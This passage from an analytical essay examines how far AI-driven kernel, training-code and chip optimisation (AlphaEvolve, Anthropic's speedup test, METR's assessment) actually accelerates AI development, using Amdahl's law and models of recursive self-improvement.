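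He and colleagues also tested the trained models on standard benchmarks. In three comparisons with the reference programs, the average score changed by between −0.68 and +0.93 points, and they conclude that the programs are interchangeable. But one model scored 4.7 points lower than the reference model on a reasoning test and 4.3 lower on a mathematics test, although their final losses were almost identical (1.3227 and 1.3226). These drops may be chance, since the model scored higher on four other tests, but one run per program is too few to tell.

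### Anthropic's 52× speedup

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the average speedup rose from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

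A 52× speedup is possible only if the starting code was very slow. If the computation and the chip stayed the same, the original code ran at no more than 1/52, or 1.9%, of the chip's peak rate. If the final version reached 40% of peak, the original ran at less than 0.8%. A large training run that already reaches 40% could not speed up this much, because it would have to run at more than 20 times its chips' peak rate.

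Anthropic also warns in a footnote against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends so much on the starting code. The essay doesn't specify the hardware or what the correctness checks allow, so part of the gain could come from a changed training method or lower precision.

The test is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. The models all start from the same code, and the newest model's version runs about 17 times as fast as the version written by the model from a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that Claude is now "superhuman" at this kind of work, but the human figure of 4× is only what someone can do in a working day, and an expert with several weeks might also get far beyond it.

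The low gains in ForgeTrain don't contradict this progress. Its H100 tests used Claude Opus 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, but started from much better-tuned code.

### What has AlphaEvolve changed in chips?

Faster chips would raise the limit on how fast software can run. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis tools turn this description into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaEvolve the description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Google had already optimised this circuit heavily. The goal was to reduce its area and power use without changing its function.

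AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in nine bits. If a circuit reserves twelve bits for the sum, the extra three take up space and can use power without carrying any information.

TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But the synthesis tools independently found the same saving later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. The paper gives no figures for the area or power saved. The experiment shows that AlphaEvolve can make a correct change to a real circuit, but it doesn't show that the change made the chip faster.

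In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, describes a circuit in these chips as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the silicon. His description doesn't sound like the removal of spare bits, so this may be a different circuit. Again, there are no figures for area, power or speed.

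According to the announcement, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, work that previously took people months. It also reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software, which simulates how light prints circuit patterns on silicon, several times as fast. The announcement doesn't describe the old code, and a faster simulation doesn't necessarily lead to a faster chip.

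As with kernels, the effect on the whole chip depends on how much of the chip the improved part makes up. If a circuit takes up 10% of a chip's area and an agent makes it 5% smaller, the chip shrinks by 0.5%. Savings in design time are limited in a similar way. Chip projects often take years. If an agent cuts one stage of a three-year project from four months to one, the chip arrives at most three months (about 8%) sooner, and only if the other stages don't cause a delay.

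### Better software for new chips

Agents may help new chips more by writing software for them, as Meta's KernelEvolve agents do for its MTIA chip. Novikov and colleagues say they worked on Gemini's tiling rule partly to speed up kernel design for "emerging hardware".

He and colleagues tested agents on the same 1-billion-weight model with two types of chip. On two H100s, the agents raised MFU from 48.5% with Megatron-LM to 50.8%. On two of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, they raised it from 40.2% with MindSpeed, Huawei's framework, to 46.4%. The gap in MFU between the chips shrank from 8.3 to 4.4 percentage points. The agents needed about three to five rounds of changes to beat the reference programs on the Ascend chips, and roughly 12 to 20 on the H100s.

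Software for running models may have much more room for improvement. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the starting code for three language models on Ascend chips ran at 2.0%, 2.8% and 14.8% of the hardware limit. On NVIDIA's H20, the starting code for inference tasks ran at 9% to 70%. The models differ, and the two lowest figures are extrapolations from part of the workload, so the gap between the chips is uncertain. Less familiar hardware also seems harder for agents. Of the 130 scored attempts, four failed because the software wouldn't start properly, and three of those were on the same Ascend task.

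Quicker software development lets a company use more of a chip's speed early in the chip's life. Suppose a new chip starts at half the speed it will eventually reach, and specialists need six months to close the gap at a steady rate. In its first 18 months, the chip then does as much work as it would in 16.5 months at full speed. If agents close the gap in one month, it does 17.75 months' worth, or 7.6% more. The gain is larger if the initial software is worse or the chip becomes outdated sooner, and close to zero if the manufacturer supplies well-tuned software on the first day.

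## Do the gains add up to faster AI development?

AlphaEvolve ran on two Gemini 2.0 models when it found the tiling rule that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI system made its successors slightly cheaper to train. If a developer uses the saving to train a better model, and that model finds further savings, each improvement could lead to the next. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which machines design ever better machines, as an "intelligence explosion".

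Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's gains so far "moderate" and say an improvement takes months to reach the next version. They also suggest that developers could train the next base model on AlphaEvolve's results, so that it starts with some of the skill AlphaEvolve now gets from thousands of attempts. This second route doesn't depend on cheaper training. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an AI-designed method for multiplying matrices among the "minor examples" of AI helping to build AI.

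### A head start or a faster pace?

A single saving puts a developer ahead but doesn't make later progress any faster. How far ahead depends on how quickly computing power grows anyway. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At 5× a year, a gain in training throughput by a factor G is worth

days = 365 × ln G / ln 5

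| Gain in training throughput | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% (about the gain for Gemini) | 2 days |
| 10% | 22 days |
| 17.7% (ForgeTrain's mixture-of-experts program) | 37 days |
| 2× | 157 days |
| 2.5× (the ceiling for a run at 40% MFU) | 208 days |

If compute grew 4× a year instead of 5×, each figure would be 16% higher. Algorithms also improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. That 3× gain, multiplied by 5× growth in compute, makes 15× a year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals 1.4 days of growth and a doubling equals about 93 days.

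A one-time 10% gain puts a developer 22 days ahead, and that lead doesn't grow. A permanently faster pace requires new gains every year. An extra 10% each year would raise compute growth from 5× to 5.5×, so any given increase in compute would take about 6% less time. An extra doubling each year would cut that time by 30%, but a run at 40% MFU has room for only one doubling.

New chips and model designs create room for more savings, and agents could find large gains with every generation. However, much of this work only restores the utilisation lost in switching to the new chip or design, which may help explain why MFU hasn't risen since 2022.

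### Does each saving lead to a larger one?

Suppose the first saving is g, and every round of the loop produces a saving r times as large as the one before. For small savings and r below 1, the total is

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

Suppose the first round saves 1% and each later round saves r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, all the rounds together save 2%. If r is 0.9, they save 10%, but reaching 9% takes 22 rounds, or 11 years at six months a round. If r is 1, every round saves another 1%. The savings grow from round to round only if r is above 1.

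Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold. His "reproduction number" is the boost that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. In his basic model, more researchers or more chips speed up progress without changing this number. The length of a development cycle also limits the pace. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5× every six months, however much research the developer does in between. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth would probably stop accelerating once developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

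Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from three links. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

- Doubling effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, raises the score by about 4.5 points.
- Each extra point raises research effort by some percentage, which is the least certain link.
- In the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.

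With these values, the loop sustains itself if a one-point increase in score raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching models alone would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by at least 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them 4× as productive. A rise in productivity from 1× to 4× over 16 points is 9% per point, which corresponds to an r of about 0.56. A 1% gain in training throughput would then grow to 2.3% after all the rounds, making it worth about five days instead of two.

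Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4× very likely too high. In METR's survey of technical workers (2026), the median respondent put the rise in the value of their work at 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. With 2×, r is only 0.28. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the multiplier for staff had risen from 2× to 4× over the last four points, each of those points would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

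All these estimates of r come from surveys about AI assistance in general, and r is probably much smaller for kernels alone. A 1% saving in training improves the model by about 0.065 points, or a fifteenth of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. An improvement that small is unlikely to help the model find another 1% saving in its training code.

### Why kernel gains could be a short spurt

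The loop can also start strongly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one of two parts of the training process. If total compute is the sum of what the two parts use, the algebra is the same as in Amdahl's law. When each part uses half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, overall efficiency doubles, and then the loop stops unless AI can improve the other part.

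Some parts also have little room to improve, and the researchers give kernel efficiency as an example. Algorithms that reduce the amount of computation have improved by much larger factors.

AI is likely to help most where tests need little time and hardware, which would limit the feedback loop from faster code to faster AI development. An agent can time a kernel in seconds on one GPU, while a fair test of a new model architecture may need a long training run on many. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an optimising agent to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. A series of impressive kernel results could therefore come just before the savings run out, and is little evidence of whether agents can find harder improvements.

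### How much of AI research is kernel work?

Amdahl's law applies to a research team's time as well as a chip's. Suppose kernel work takes 5% of the team's effort and agents make it 50× faster. The whole then speeds up by

1 / (0.95 + 0.05/50) = 1.05×

If a team spends 5% of its time writing kernels, fully automating that work would speed up development by a factor of only 1.053. The 5% is an assumption, and a team moving to a new chip may spend far more of its time on kernels.

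This calculation assumes that researchers go on doing the same work, but faster optimisation could change what they try. Suppose a new type of attention needs 20% less arithmetic than the current one, but its first kernel uses the chip only half as well. Training then takes 1.6 times as long, so the team may drop the idea, even though training would take only 0.8 times as long with a kernel as efficient as the current one. Few teams can spend two to eight weeks of expert work on a kernel for every idea, but an agent that needs a day could make it practical to test each idea fairly. The gain would then come from the better design, and couldn't be predicted from a profile of the team's old working hours.

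AI-driven code optimisation plausibly speeds up AI development, but nobody has measured by how much. Novikov and colleagues point out that ordinary autotuning interrupts researchers whenever an input shape changes, because the search has to run again. They say AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, which avoids this, speeds up the Gemini team's research, but they don't give a figure.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers some indirect evidence. Participants have made training 33× as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimates that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, according to the technology site The Decoder. At that rate, the full speedup took about 5,600 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so making ideas easier to test could save a lot of work. AI agents had made only small contributions by the time of METR's analysis.

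Code in general takes a much larger share of research effort than kernels do. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gets a speedup of more than 2× per researcher from all of his models, though he doesn't take the 8× increase in code to mean 8× as much research. He assumes in these models that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

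Commenters on Kwa's note considered the case in which every result needs a fixed amount of code. If coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the output of both results and code. An eightfold rise in code output therefore means that coding took at least seven eighths of the time, that the code has become wordier, or that researchers now write more code per result. In the last case, researchers may be testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. That would support the argument about trials that take little effort, but it would also mean that the number of results has grown less than the amount of code.

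### Has AI development already sped up?

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic and covers AI assistance in all kinds of research. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks and examined internal data, including unreleased models' scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

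Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower than METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5× or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7×. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimates have therefore moved towards 2× within weeks, though the lower end of METR's interval is still 1.5×.

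Better kernels can't explain an acceleration of this size. Effective compute grows 15× a year at the combined rate, so doubling the pace would take another 15× every year. Raising MFU from 40% to 100% would give a one-time gain of 2.5×, or about four months of progress. If AI is behind most of the acceleration, it must be helping with a lot of other work too, such as designing experiments, preparing data and writing research code.

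The interval also understates the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4× when the analysis includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which progress may be unusually fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. In staff polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12× as productive, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

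AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were trained and used in a new way, which could have had the same effect even if people had written all the code.

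Progress can also double in pace without the loop sustaining itself. If r = 0.5, the loop turns every 1% of growth from outside sources, such as new chips, into 2%, but progress slows again if the outside growth stops. METR's result and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues can therefore both be right, though they aren't fully independent because Cunningham also works at METR.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR was still working at Anthropic when he called for slower development. Whether his claim is correct depends partly on how recursive self-improvement is defined. Two writers of the paper Cunningham co-authored explain in a note for METR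 (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for full automation or for growth that keeps accelerating. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain meets the loosest definition. The METR assessment supports Amodei's broader point that AI has sped up the work, but Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

### How far is the loop from sustaining itself?

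Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the difference could come from how far one trusts the staff estimates. If Claude had made Anthropic's researchers 1.3× to 1.6× as productive, instead of 4×, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would also require the loop to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong.

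According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam also argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each further advance needs much more compute and money, and that progress hasn't accelerated. METR's findings, published two months later, weaken the last argument but not the other two. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam that returns are diminishing, because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

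However, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an improvement can take more work than the last one and still arrive sooner if more researchers work in parallel or share their results better. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, expects a sudden change in AI research like the recent one in mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks both fields reward a persistent search through many overlooked ideas. Kernel optimisation fits that description well, but it's less clear that the rest of AI research does, since testing a new training method costs far more than testing a kernel and often gives a less definite answer.

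### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether software could keep improving on a fixed number of chips if AI agents did all the research, with each improvement helping them make the next. If this loop can accelerate, AI could become very powerful very quickly even without new chips.

One objection is that research also depends on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If agents propose ten times as many designs but the chips can test no more than before, most of the extra designs are of little use. Running the agents also takes chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown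 100-fold in six months. It's uncertain how well clever planning can replace experiments, and a study that tried to estimate this from past spending was inconclusive.

Another objection is that some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

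With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling only A leaves capability at 100, because the run is too small to benefit. Doubling both raises it to 400. Past algorithms seem to have helped large runs most, but researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected more compute. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might look for different algorithms.

If faster kernels make a research cluster's code run 1.5× as fast, the same chips can test 1.5× as many designs. Agents also need very little compute to find these speedups, so a chip shortage would hinder kernel optimisation less than any other part of AI research. However, the total possible speedup is small, so it can delay the shortage only once.

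METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, which changed several times during the assessment. Power shortages, high costs or local opposition could still slow the construction of data centres. Local opposition ended at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. The slower compute grows, the more time each software gain saves. If training compute grew 2× a year instead of 5×, a 10% gain in throughput would equal 50 days of growth rather than 22.
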